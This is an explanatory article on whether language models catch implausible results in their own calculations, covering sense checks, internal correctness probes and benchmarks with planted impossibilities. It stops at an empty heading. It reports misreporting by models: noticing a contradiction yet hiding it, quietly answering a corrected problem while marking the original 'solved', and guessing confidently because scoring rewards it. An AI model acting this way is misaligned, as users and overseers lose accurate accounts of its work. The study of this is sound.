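# Can language models catch implausible results in their own quantitative work?

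## What a sense check can and cannot show

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them for quantitative work, including engineering calculations, statistical analyses and spreadsheets that value a company. Developers call a model an agent when it works through such a job in many steps, with tools such as code or a spreadsheet.

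Language models occasionally produce a number and add that it cannot be right. Such a warning comes from a sense check, which tests whether a result is plausible given its sign, size, units and agreement with other figures. A sense check that a model runs on its own output, whether or not anyone asked for it, is a self-check. Users who have seen a few good warnings may start to take the lack of a warning as a sign that a result is right. How far they can rely on this depends on which wrong results a sense check can catch. A hypothetical merger shows how the same mistake can be caught in one case and missed in the next.

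### A worked example

In this invented example, two firms plan to merge. One has an enterprise value (the value of the business before deducting its debt) of $400 million and the other $250 million, for a total of $650 million. The merger will save $12 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth $12 million / 0.10 = $120 million, so the merged firm has an enterprise value of $770 million.

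Synergy is the amount by which the merged firm's value exceeds the total value of the two firms apart. In his valuation slides, Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, first values each firm independently by discounting its expected cash flows at its own cost of capital. Adding the two values gives the combined firm's value without synergy. Subtracting that sum from the merged firm's value, including savings, gives a synergy of 770 − 650 = 120.

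Suppose the language model makes a mistake at this last step. It subtracts the merged firm's net debt (debt less cash) of 160 from the 770 and gets 610, which is an equity value, the part of the firm's value that belongs to shareholders. The model then compares 610 with 650 and reports a synergy of −40.

The negative sign ought to prompt a warning. The inputs include savings from the merger but no costs, so they can't make the merged firm worth less than its parts. A model that notices this conflict can tell the user that the figure looks wrong and recheck the calculation. It will find that 610 is the merged firm's value after subtracting debt, while 650 is the two firms' combined value before subtracting it. The correct gain is 120, whether calculated before debt (770 − 650) or after debt, using the two firms' combined equity of 490 (610 − 490).

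If the net debt is 60 and everything else stays the same, including the mistake, the model gets 770 − 60 = 710, compares it with 650 and reports a synergy of +60. That is half the true figure, but it passes the sign check because it is positive. The faulty method always returns *S* − *D*, where *S* is the true synergy and *D* is the net debt, so the result is negative only when the debt is larger than the synergy, which is 120 here. At a net debt of 5, the model would report 115, which few readers would question.

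A different check, comparing the synergy with the value of the savings, would catch the +60. The savings are worth 120 and nothing else in the calculation adds or removes value, so the synergy must also be 120. The result is 60 too low, which is exactly the net debt, and this strongly suggests that the net debt caused the error.

People make these mistakes too. The consultancy Andersen calls confusing enterprise value with equity value a simple but critical mistake. IESE (2008), a business school, recounts a 2007 audit that put a negative value on an aeronautical company's shares, although the forecasts of cash flow to its stockholders had always been positive. Someone should have caught that error from the negative sign alone.

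A negative synergy is a reason to investigate, however, and does not prove an error, because real mergers can destroy value. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, measured how share prices moved when firms announced acquisitions. From 1998 through 2001, bidders' losses exceeded targets' gains by $134 billion. A few announcements by extremely highly valued firms produced that total, and without them the bidders' shareholders would have gained overall. The losses are consistent with negative synergies, though the three economists think part of them most likely came from investors revising their estimates of what the bidders were worth on their own. So a model that values a real merger, with integration costs and departing customers among its inputs, could correctly return −40. That result is more suspicious in the invented case only because the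 inputs rule out a loss.

### The main kinds of check

A check can test other properties of a result besides its sign. It can also compare the result with known cases if there are data on them, and some data exist for merger synergies. *Are Merger Synergy Disclosures Credible?* (Ellahie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,176 US acquisitions announced between 2004 and 2021. In the 1,836 where the acquirer quantified the expected synergy, the figure averaged 1.5% of combined firm value, with a median of 0.9%. For each kind of check, the table gives one result that would fail and one wrong result that would pass.

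| Check | A result that fails it | A wrong result that passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Shares worth less than zero in a firm with only positive cash flows to shareholders | A synergy of +60 where the true figure is 120 |
| Hard bounds | A probability of 1.3 | A probability of 0.3 that should be 0.6 |
| Units | A saving of 12 a year added to a value of 650, to make 662 | An equity value set against an enterprise value, both in millions of dollars |
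| Order of magnitude | A village shop with yearly sales of $900 million | Yearly sales that are 20% too high |
| Totals that must reconcile | Regional sales of 40, 35 and 30 under a stated total of 115 | Two regional errors that cancel out |
| Known cases | A synergy estimate of 30% of combined firm value | An estimate of 1% for a merger that will save nothing |

Some of these checks are more conclusive than others. A probability of 1.3 is certainly an error, and so is a total that does not equal the sum of its regional sales. Size and similarity to other cases are matters of degree, so someone has to decide how unusual a result must be to count as implausible. Auditors face the same difficulty. The standard of the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires the auditor to decide how large a difference from the expected value is acceptable and to investigate any significant difference.

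Comparisons with known cases can also mislead. Acquirers announce synergy figures when they have a deal to justify. In the sample of Ellahie and colleagues, 25.2% of the deals led within three years to a goodwill impairment, a write-down recording that the acquired business was worth less than its value on the books. Impairments were 2.9 percentage points more likely when the acquirer had announced a synergy figure. An estimate of 1% could be similar to the announced figures and still be too high.

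Government analysts use several of these checks under other names. *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, lists reconciling results to independent sources among its assurance activities, and boundary analysis among its techniques for testing a model. It also distinguishes verification, which is checking that an analysis meets its specified design, from validation, which is checking that it meets its users' needs. A sense check can reveal a failure of either kind, but passing one doesn't establish that the analysis meets its design or its users' needs. If the buyer's board wanted to know how much of the synergy its own shareholders would keep, 120 would be the wrong figure to give them, even though it is correctly calculated and passes every test in the table.

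### The steps of self-diagnosis

To give a useful warning about a wrong number, a model must have an expectation, compare the result with it, recognise the conflict, find the cause and report it. It can fail at any of these five steps, and several of the failures look alike to the user, who sees only an answer with no warning. Auditing research divides the work in a similar way. According to *Analytical Procedures*, an introduction for auditors, Hirst and Koonce (1996) broke it into developing an expectation, generating explanations, searching for information and evaluating the explanations, making a decision, and documenting it.

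The expectation has to come from somewhere other than the result. Under the standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, an auditor builds it from plausible relationships that can reasonably be expected to exist. *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures*, in CPA Practice Advisor, repeats the board's example of an auditor who uses the amount of a company's debt and the year's interest rates to estimate its interest expense, then compares the estimate with the recorded expense. PCAOB (2024), a proposal for a new standard, would have barred auditors from deriving the expectation from the company's own amount, a practice known as circular auditing. A model's check of its own work can be circular in the same way. If it tests its −40 by subtracting 650 from 610 again, it will get −40 again. Starting from the yearly savings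 instead gives 120, which the model can compare with the −40.

A model may know enough to form an expectation about a result but never check the result against it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on problems with flawed premises. They seldom objected unprompted but did so far more often when the prompt asked them to look for flaws, so they often had the relevant knowledge without comparing the premises against it.

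A model can run the right comparison and still fail to recognize the problem because it misreads the result. It might attribute the −40 to the cost of the merged firm's debts, a plausible but false explanation. Yang and Wang (2026) collected failed replies in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. Some never examined the flaw, while others ran a revealing check but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

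Finding the cause seems to be easy in some settings and very hard in others. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. On average the models detected 51.5% of the flaws, but once they had detected one, they could usually locate it and choose a serviceable response. By contrast, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, reports that models can repair an error in their own reasoning when told where it is, but cannot reliably find it themselves. The most likely reason for the difference is length, since a request contains a few claims while a long calculation has dozens of places where the error could be.

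In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that had to point to the faulty step in their own reasoning chose a later step than stronger models did when judging the same text. That would fit a tendency to pick the line where the error becomes visible. In the merger, this is the line with −40 on it, although the debt entered one line earlier. Locating an error also doesn't guarantee that a model can fix it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its answers when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when given hints about which words looked suspect. The gain is small, though the hints were approximate and exact ones might help more.

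The last step is to report the flaw where the user will see it. This step can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. Yang and Wang found replies in which a model stated the flaw in an impossible problem but still marked the problem as solved.

### Flawed inputs, own errors and requests to check

One difference between studies that matters when reading their results is where the mistake came from. In the merger example, the model made the error itself by comparing 610 with 650. If the user had instead entered 400 for the first firm when 400 was really its equity value, the model could have done every later step correctly and still reported the wrong synergy. A model can correct its own mistake, but only the user or a source document can supply the right input. If the model guesses the input without saying so, it hides a problem that the user needed to know about.

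How well a model catches users' mistakes is weak evidence of how well it catches its own. Tests with false premises measure whether a model objects to somebody else's claim. *The Self-Correction Illusion* kept a wrong intermediate result the same and changed only the label showing where it came from, and the label affected whether models openly flagged the error.

It also matters whether the user asked for the check. To give an unprompted warning, a model has to notice the problem while working on a task whose stated aim is an answer. A user who asks for a check already thinks something might be wrong, and the request passes that idea on to the model. Results obtained with a prompt such as "check this for errors" therefore overstate how well a model will catch errors when a user asks only for the synergy.

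Asking for a check does not always help, at least with people. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems, and told another ten to check each step after finishing it. The solvers caught their own errors mostly by noticing that a computation gave an extreme value, which is a simple sense check. The instructions to check eliminated nine errors, but people tended to follow them without much thought.

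### Measures of reliability

Sensitivity is the share of wrong results that receive a warning. The solvers in Allwood and Montgomery's study detected 25 of their 56 errors, a sensitivity of about 45%. Sensitivity depends on the mix of errors. If the model makes the same mistake in ten versions of the merger, with net debts of 20, 40 and so on up to 200, all ten synergies are wrong but only four are negative, so the sign check has a sensitivity of 40%. It would be zero if all the firms had little debt.

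A false alarm is a warning about a result that is correct. False alarms waste the reader's time, and a reader who sees too many stops reading warnings. Sensitivity means little without the false alarm rate, since a model that warned about every number would never miss an error.

Precision is the share of warnings that concern wrong results. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports figures for a detector that reads a model's internal activity, not for warnings that the model itself writes. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, which gives a precision of 178 / 200, or 89%. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from these two counts because they leave out the errors that the detector missed. Flagging an error also does not ensure that the model corrects it. When prompted to look again at the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the real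 errors, about 21 of the 178, and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

Precision also depends on how often results are wrong. Imagine a model that warns about 80% of its wrong results and 10% of its correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 results are wrong, it issues 240 justified warnings and 70 false alarms, a precision of 77%. If only 20 are wrong, it issues 16 justified warnings and 98 false alarms, and precision drops to 14%. In many experiments, at least half of the problems contain a planted flaw, so the reported precision will be higher than what users see in work that is mostly right. The error rate also matters when a human reviewer has to decide which results to reread.

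Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence and ninety are correct, it is well calibrated for those answers. A model that states 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. For that, its confidence must be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. There is some evidence that stated confidence carries this kind of information. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), models' stated confidence predicted whether they would detect their own errors, well beyond what the probabilities of the words in the answer could predict. The experiments used two fairly small models, on trivia questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and neither task involves a calculation.

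## Measurements inside models: why an error can go unnoticed

Checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it. The merger calculation has several steps, while comparing the synergy with the value of the savings takes one. On this view, a model that can value a merger should have little trouble detecting a bad result. The opposing view is that a model checking its own work still lacks whatever knowledge it lacked when it made the mistake. If it hasn't learned that equity value and enterprise value differ, rereading the calculation won't help.

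Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the first view a mathematical form. They compare how often a model writes errors with how often it misjudges whether a given text is valid, in a test where half the texts are valid and half are errors drawn at random. For a model fresh from pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text, they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

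Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that should be small after pretraining. If both terms are close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the texts writes errors at least 20% of the time.

This offers less support for self-checking than it seems to, because judging is easier than writing when the errors are random, and a model's own errors are not a random sample. The judge in the proof consists of the model's own probabilities, and a text counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|. An error that the model is especially prone to write will be above that threshold, so it also counts as valid.

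Kalai and colleagues give an example of such a gap. Asked ten separate times to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". They attribute the error to models reading text as chunks called tokens instead of single letters, and the same model would face the same obstacle if it checked its answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. This different method got around the gap, much as starting from the yearly savings does in the merger example.

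### Computing a sum and validating it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can read and alter these numbers in open models, whose internals anyone can download.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model read a short word problem that added two single-digit numbers, followed by a worked solution, and then completed a sentence calling the solution valid or invalid. Some flawed solutions contained one wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others repeated the wrong number, so that Jane also had 16 apples. The researchers paired each flawed solution with a correct one and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly.

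| Model | Only the sum is wrong | Only the final answer is wrong | Both show the same wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models could predict the right result for every sum in the test, so the low scores in the last column don't come from an inability to add. The model with mathematical training was the best at catching a single wrong number and the worst at catching a repeated one.

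To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which components affected the verdict. It depended in large part on what they call consistency heads, components in the lower to middle layers that respond to whether the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. When both numbers contained the same error, their digits still matched. Copying the activity of a few of these heads (six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B) from a run with one wrong number into a run with two made the models much better at catching the repeated error. This is good evidence that the heads drive the verdict rather than just correlate with it.

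The components that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers, so the correct result is fully available only after the middle layers have made the comparison. To test this explanation, the researchers copied the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the correct result is readable, back into layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, and accuracy on single errors barely fell. Two of the other models also improved significantly, but Llama-3.2-3B did not. The results for Phi-3-Mini also fit the explanation. It was the only model in which the correct result was readable to a significant degree in the middle layers, and it caught the most repeated errors.

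The merger error would pass this kind of check, because a reply that calculates −40 and then reports −40 is internally consistent.

### Signals of correctness inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues found the correct sum with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted total of the numbers in a hidden state. Other researchers train probes to predict whether the model's answer will be right. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

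In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests from the hidden state at the end of the programming request, before the model had written any code. It scored 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on the request's length. The probe still ranks about one in eight pairs of passing and failing programs in the wrong order. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) built a detector from only fifty question-answer triples, and it scored 0.693 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

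*What Am I Missing?* (2026) tested probes on mathematics problems, from grade-school to competition level, and reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The probe scored 0.157 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 on the larger Qwen3-14B. Larger models may carry a clearer signal, but they also tend to get more answers right, and that alone can lower the score. If a model is right 85% of the time, a probe that always predicts 85% scores about 0.13 without using any information from inside the model.

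A probe may also be picking up how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined this in models that run the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once difficulty was taken into account, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Only the second ability is of much use for a sense check, because knowing that merger valuations often go wrong doesn't tell the user whether this −40 is wrong.

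Models give few warnings of errors, even though they contain a real internal signal of uneven quality. This may be partly because researchers train probes on answers already marked right or wrong, so a probe can find a pattern that the model's later layers don't use. The information may also be in the wrong place, as the correct sum was in *The Validation Gap*. Moving it doesn't always help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took single hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and inserted them into runs in which it answered at once. On average, 17% of these states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

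A model can describe a flaw and still not account for it in its verdict. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used language models to grade university-level mathematical proofs. In their written critiques, the models frequently identified substantial flaws in a proof, then gave it a passing or overly generous score. They were still too lenient when a plain pass or fail replaced the six-point scale. The models were grading other people's proofs, so attachment to an earlier answer of their own cannot explain the leniency.

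### Settling on an answer early

When a model does have its own answer, it may settle on it too early for its written reasoning to change it. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how early this happens. The researchers cut off a model's written reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately at each one. They then recorded how often these answers matched the one it gave after the full reasoning. Agreement that rises gradually means the reasoning is contributing to the answer, while agreement that is high from the start means the model had in effect already chosen, which they call premature confidence. They classified a case as premature if the rank correlation between agreement and position in the text was below 0.4.

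They applied this to two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and used another language model, o3-mini, to list the logical flaws in each piece of reasoning. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident reasoning contained an average of 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for the rest. The relative difference was smaller on law-school admission questions (5.84 and 4.36) and slight on graduate-level science (2.78 and 2.50) and multi-step puzzles (1.14 and 1.05). The abstract's claim that premature confidence "strongly predicts" flawed reasoning is fair for the commonsense questions but too strong for the last two sets. Wrong answers don't explain the whole difference, since it remained among correctly answered commonsense questions, where 12.5% of prematurely confident cases had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others (at a cut-off of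 0.5).

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. In one case the model had to pick an idea that a man called James would dislike. Its reasoning came to favour the view that he would like one of the options, but its final choice contradicted that. At every cut-off, at least 92% of the immediate answers already agreed with the final one. If a model has already settled on an answer in this way, it could note a conflict in a later self-check and still leave the number unchanged.

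Early agreement is harmless when the question is easy and the model knows the answer. Gai and colleagues therefore propose a remedy that uses the correct answer. During reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training strengthens those that score well, they cut each attempt off at six points and measured the share of immediate answers that were correct at each point. They multiplied the six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, added the results, and subtracted that total, times a constant, from the attempt's score. An attempt with only correct answers at every point has a total of zero, so its score doesn't change. If the share of correct answers climbs evenly from 0 to 1, the total is −0.7, and subtracting it raises the score.

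The gains varied widely. On a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1%, and the share of replies with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.4%. Three Qwen3 models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 percentage points on science questions. On the AIME 2025 competition, the share of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, but that is a gain of only two problems, from 11 to 13 out of 30.

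Part of the large Countdown gain is unrelated to premature confidence, because the method also gives partial credit to failed attempts that pass through the right answer. When Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to correct attempts, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. They did not test whether the trained models warn users about wrong results. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics problems with an added misleading hint. On AIME problems, the new training raised the share of replies that acknowledged the hint from 15.2% to 22.2%.

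### Scoring that rewards an answer

A model could detect a doubtful result and still have learned to report it without comment. Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of scoring models encourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its answer would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so guessing gives a higher expected score at any confidence above zero. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. Developers use such scores when they choose and adjust models, so the habit of guessing can survive later training that aims to reduce errors.

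Their first proposal was to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the deduction is 3. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, a slip that anyone can catch by putting 0.75 into the formula.)

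*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) added an experiment with 4,326 factual questions and four of the leading models of late 2025. The table gives each model's accuracy and its score when a wrong answer loses one point, first without the scoring rule in the question and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with penalty, rule unstated | Score with penalty, rule stated |
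|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it gave fewer wrong answers (30%) than GPT-5 (44%) or Grok 4 (47%) because it declined to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues caution that they ran the models on default settings and did not design a controlled comparison between them. Stating the rule improved all four scores (last column), so the models had some sense of which answers were doubtful but did not fully act on it until they were told the rule. That sense was limited, since all four scored below zero with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, which is worse than declining every question.

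The experiment also shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy might drop a useful check. The researchers had each model answer twice, compare its two answers and decline if they disagreed. With the rule unstated, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score under the one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52.

The argument applies less directly to warnings than to refusals. If the model reports −40 and adds that the figure looks wrong, an accuracy score gives it zero with or without the warning. If it reports 120 with a needless warning, it probably still gets the point, unless the grader marks down hedged answers. Accuracy scoring therefore does not reward warnings, but it does not clearly penalize them when they come with an answer. The questions in the experiment also tested recall of facts, where doubt means that the model does not know the answer. In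 *The Validation Gap*, the models could do the sums correctly but still called wrong results valid, and no change in scoring would make a model report a conflict it had not detected.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts the theory's argument but notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, without separating them by experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with unanswerable questions, which are about equally hard for the model but have different honest answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists another possible source, training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. For example, a user who hopes the merger will pay off may not rate a warning highly.

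### From short sums to long analyses

The measurements inside models come mostly from systems far smaller than those people use for financial work. The largest probed model named in this section has 14 billion parameters, and the validation study used none above 3.8 billion. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that their results may not extend to larger models, other operations or harder problems, and that their method for tracing components is an approximation. Their percentages are no guide to how often a current model will miss an error in a spreadsheet. Premature confidence might be worse in larger models, since it increased with size across three Qwen3 models before any reinforcement learning, but the largest of these had only 8 billion parameters.

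The form of the test matters as much as the size of the model. In the validation study, the model had to judge someone else's solution in one word. A model that reasons in writing can recalculate 5 + 8 and write down 13, which its lower layers can then read when it produces the next word. Writing the result down has the same effect as the researchers' copying of layer 22 into layer 1, and so does running code. So a current model with room to reason could avoid this particular failure if it recalculates rather than just rereads, though premature confidence is a reason to doubt that it will always recalculate.

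A consistency check compares a model's figures with each other, so it cannot detect an error that the model has carried through correctly, whatever the model's size. In a long analysis, a wrong figure from an early step may appear in a dozen later cells, a chart and the summary, and all of them will agree. If current models still rely on consistency, they should catch a total that differs between two pages much more often than a wrong input repeated on every page.

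## Experiments with planted impossibilities

By planting flaws in problems, experimenters can count how often a model fails to object when it should. They can't do this in ordinary work, because nobody knows in advance which results are wrong. Many of the planted flaws are conflicts between two figures, which a model that checks for consistency ought to catch.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (May 2025), an early example, planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems. Models objected much more often when asked to look for flaws. GPT-4o objected to 11.0% of the flawed problems unprompted and 57.4% when asked. For o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, the rates were 4.0% and 74.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unprompted rate, 40.5%.

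One possible reason for the low rates is that models sometimes notice a contradiction but don't report it. A knitting problem gave the amount of yarn Mariah used as both a quarter of a 364-yard skein and 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction in its reasoning, but then ignored the quarter and didn't mention the conflict in its answer to the user. The researchers suspected that o4-mini did the same, but they did not count how often this happened.

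### Thirty pairs of mechanics problems

In October 2026, Yang and Wang gave 14 current models 30 pairs of engineering problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a twin in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation physically impossible. In one twin, a beam is loaded when it would already have collapsed, and in another, a turbine disk spins faster than the speed at which it bursts. The valid problem tests whether a model can do the calculation.

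The answer keys needed to be more reliable than the models, so two independent numerical methods had to agree to within one part in a million on every graded answer. A separate engineering program, OpenSees, confirmed the flaws in three of the five families of problems.

Yang and Wang prompted the model to act as an expert mechanical engineer, calculate without tools, and end with a machine-readable answer that included a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt did not mention flaws. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer. Yang and Wang separately measured recognition, meaning that the reply stated the flaw.

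One pair of problems describes a 7.8-metre beam lying on ground that can push it up but can't pull it down. Loads of 130 and 510 kilonewtons press on it at 3.7 and 6.2 metres from the left end. The heavier load pushes the right side into the ground and tips the left end up by 3.49 mm, so the left 2.15 metres of the beam lose contact. A gauge at the left end shows this rise in the valid problem, but in the flawed twin it shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm, which is impossible with those loads on that ground.

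Four models each responded differently to the flawed version. GPT-6 Astra calculated a rise of about 3.49 mm, pointed out that the gauge contradicted it, and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the conflict, but it set the gauge reading aside, gave the answers for a beam with a lifted end, and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 drew the wrong conclusion from the gauge, writing that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact". Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.84 mm as the movement of the end and based its answer on that.

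The table gives the results for all 14 models. Every figure is out of 30, and a false alarm is a valid problem that the model rejected.

| Model | Valid problems solved | Flawed problems rejected | Flaws recognized | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
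| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 24 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Models that solve more valid problems also tend to reject more flawed ones, but there are large exceptions. Opus 4.8 solved more valid problems than GPT-5.5 (25 versus 18) but rejected far fewer flawed ones (7 versus 28).

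The model gpt-oss-120b rejected more valid problems than flawed ones, and its only reason each time was the difficulty of computing by hand, so its rejections can't be used to measure checking. The other 13 models made 279 correct rejections, 275 of which named the planted flaw, and raised 8 false alarms. Their precision was 97%, but it would fall to about 42% if only 2% of the problems were flawed and the models behaved the same way. All 8 false alarms came from GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models, while the other ten models raised none on 300 valid problems.

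### Recognition without rejection

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems they were given. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". In the other, Opus 5 gave a figure that fits no possible state of the beam.

Eight of the 11 corrections were like Fable 5.1's reply about the gauge. In two others, the problem put a load on a beam that would make it collapse, and Opus 5 instead used the largest load the beam could carry. In the last, Fable 5.1 treated a joint as loose although the problem called it tight. An engineer might make the same corrections, and one who read the full reply would see what the model had done, but software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, the structured answer contained only the status "solved"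 and a set of numbers, with no mention of the correction.

Older models mostly failed at an earlier step. In 21 of its 30 replies, Haiku 4.5 never examined the flaw. In 14 replies, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those 8 it still returned numbers for the impossible state. Those numbers are worse than a correction because they aren't right for any version of the problem.

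The recognition figures are less reliable than the rejection figures. A program scored rejection from the structured answers, but AI raters judged whether a reply had stated the flaw. The raters, GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, were also among the models tested. They agreed closely with each other, but no human expert checked their labels, and Yang and Wang finalized the categories after seeing where the raters disagreed. The claim that the models answered a corrected problem has better support because Yang and Wang also compared the models' numbers with the solutions to the corrected problems.

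The strongest models also missed more flaws in easier problems, so their high scores on these 30 pairs don't mean that they catch most flaws. Yang and Wang ran 13 of the models on 20 further pairs of standard, single-topic problems, which are easier to solve. The seven strongest models rejected 197 of 210 flawed problems (94%) in the harder set but only 97 of 140 (69%) in the easier one. They had examined the flaw in all 13 of their misses in the harder set but not in 25 of their 43 misses in the easier set. The two sets contain different kinds of flaw, so difficulty may not be the cause. One possible explanation is that the flaws in the harder set contradict something the model has to calculate anyway, whereas the easier set includes problems with missing data, where a model can make an assumption and never meet a contradiction.

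*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between recognition and rejection in smaller models when problems had missing data. The study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on math problems that have no answer, such as finding the value of an expression containing an operation that the problem never defines. The prompt explicitly allowed the answer "I don't know", yet the models gave it for only 17% to 54% of these problems.

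To test whether the models had noticed the gap, the researchers interrupted the reasoning of failed replies at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The model answered "I don't know" at an interruption in more than half of the replies that had failed by repeating themselves until they reached the length limit. The models could also often explain why the problem had no answer, but this is weaker evidence because the request to explain revealed that there was none. A probe on the models' hidden states provides stronger evidence. By the end of the reasoning, it distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time in most of the models. When Liu and colleagues monitored the hidden states and steered the model towards abstaining where they indicated a flaw, the models declined 61% to 78% of the unanswerable problems, and accuracy on answerable ones changed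 by less than 3 percentage points.

### Repeat runs

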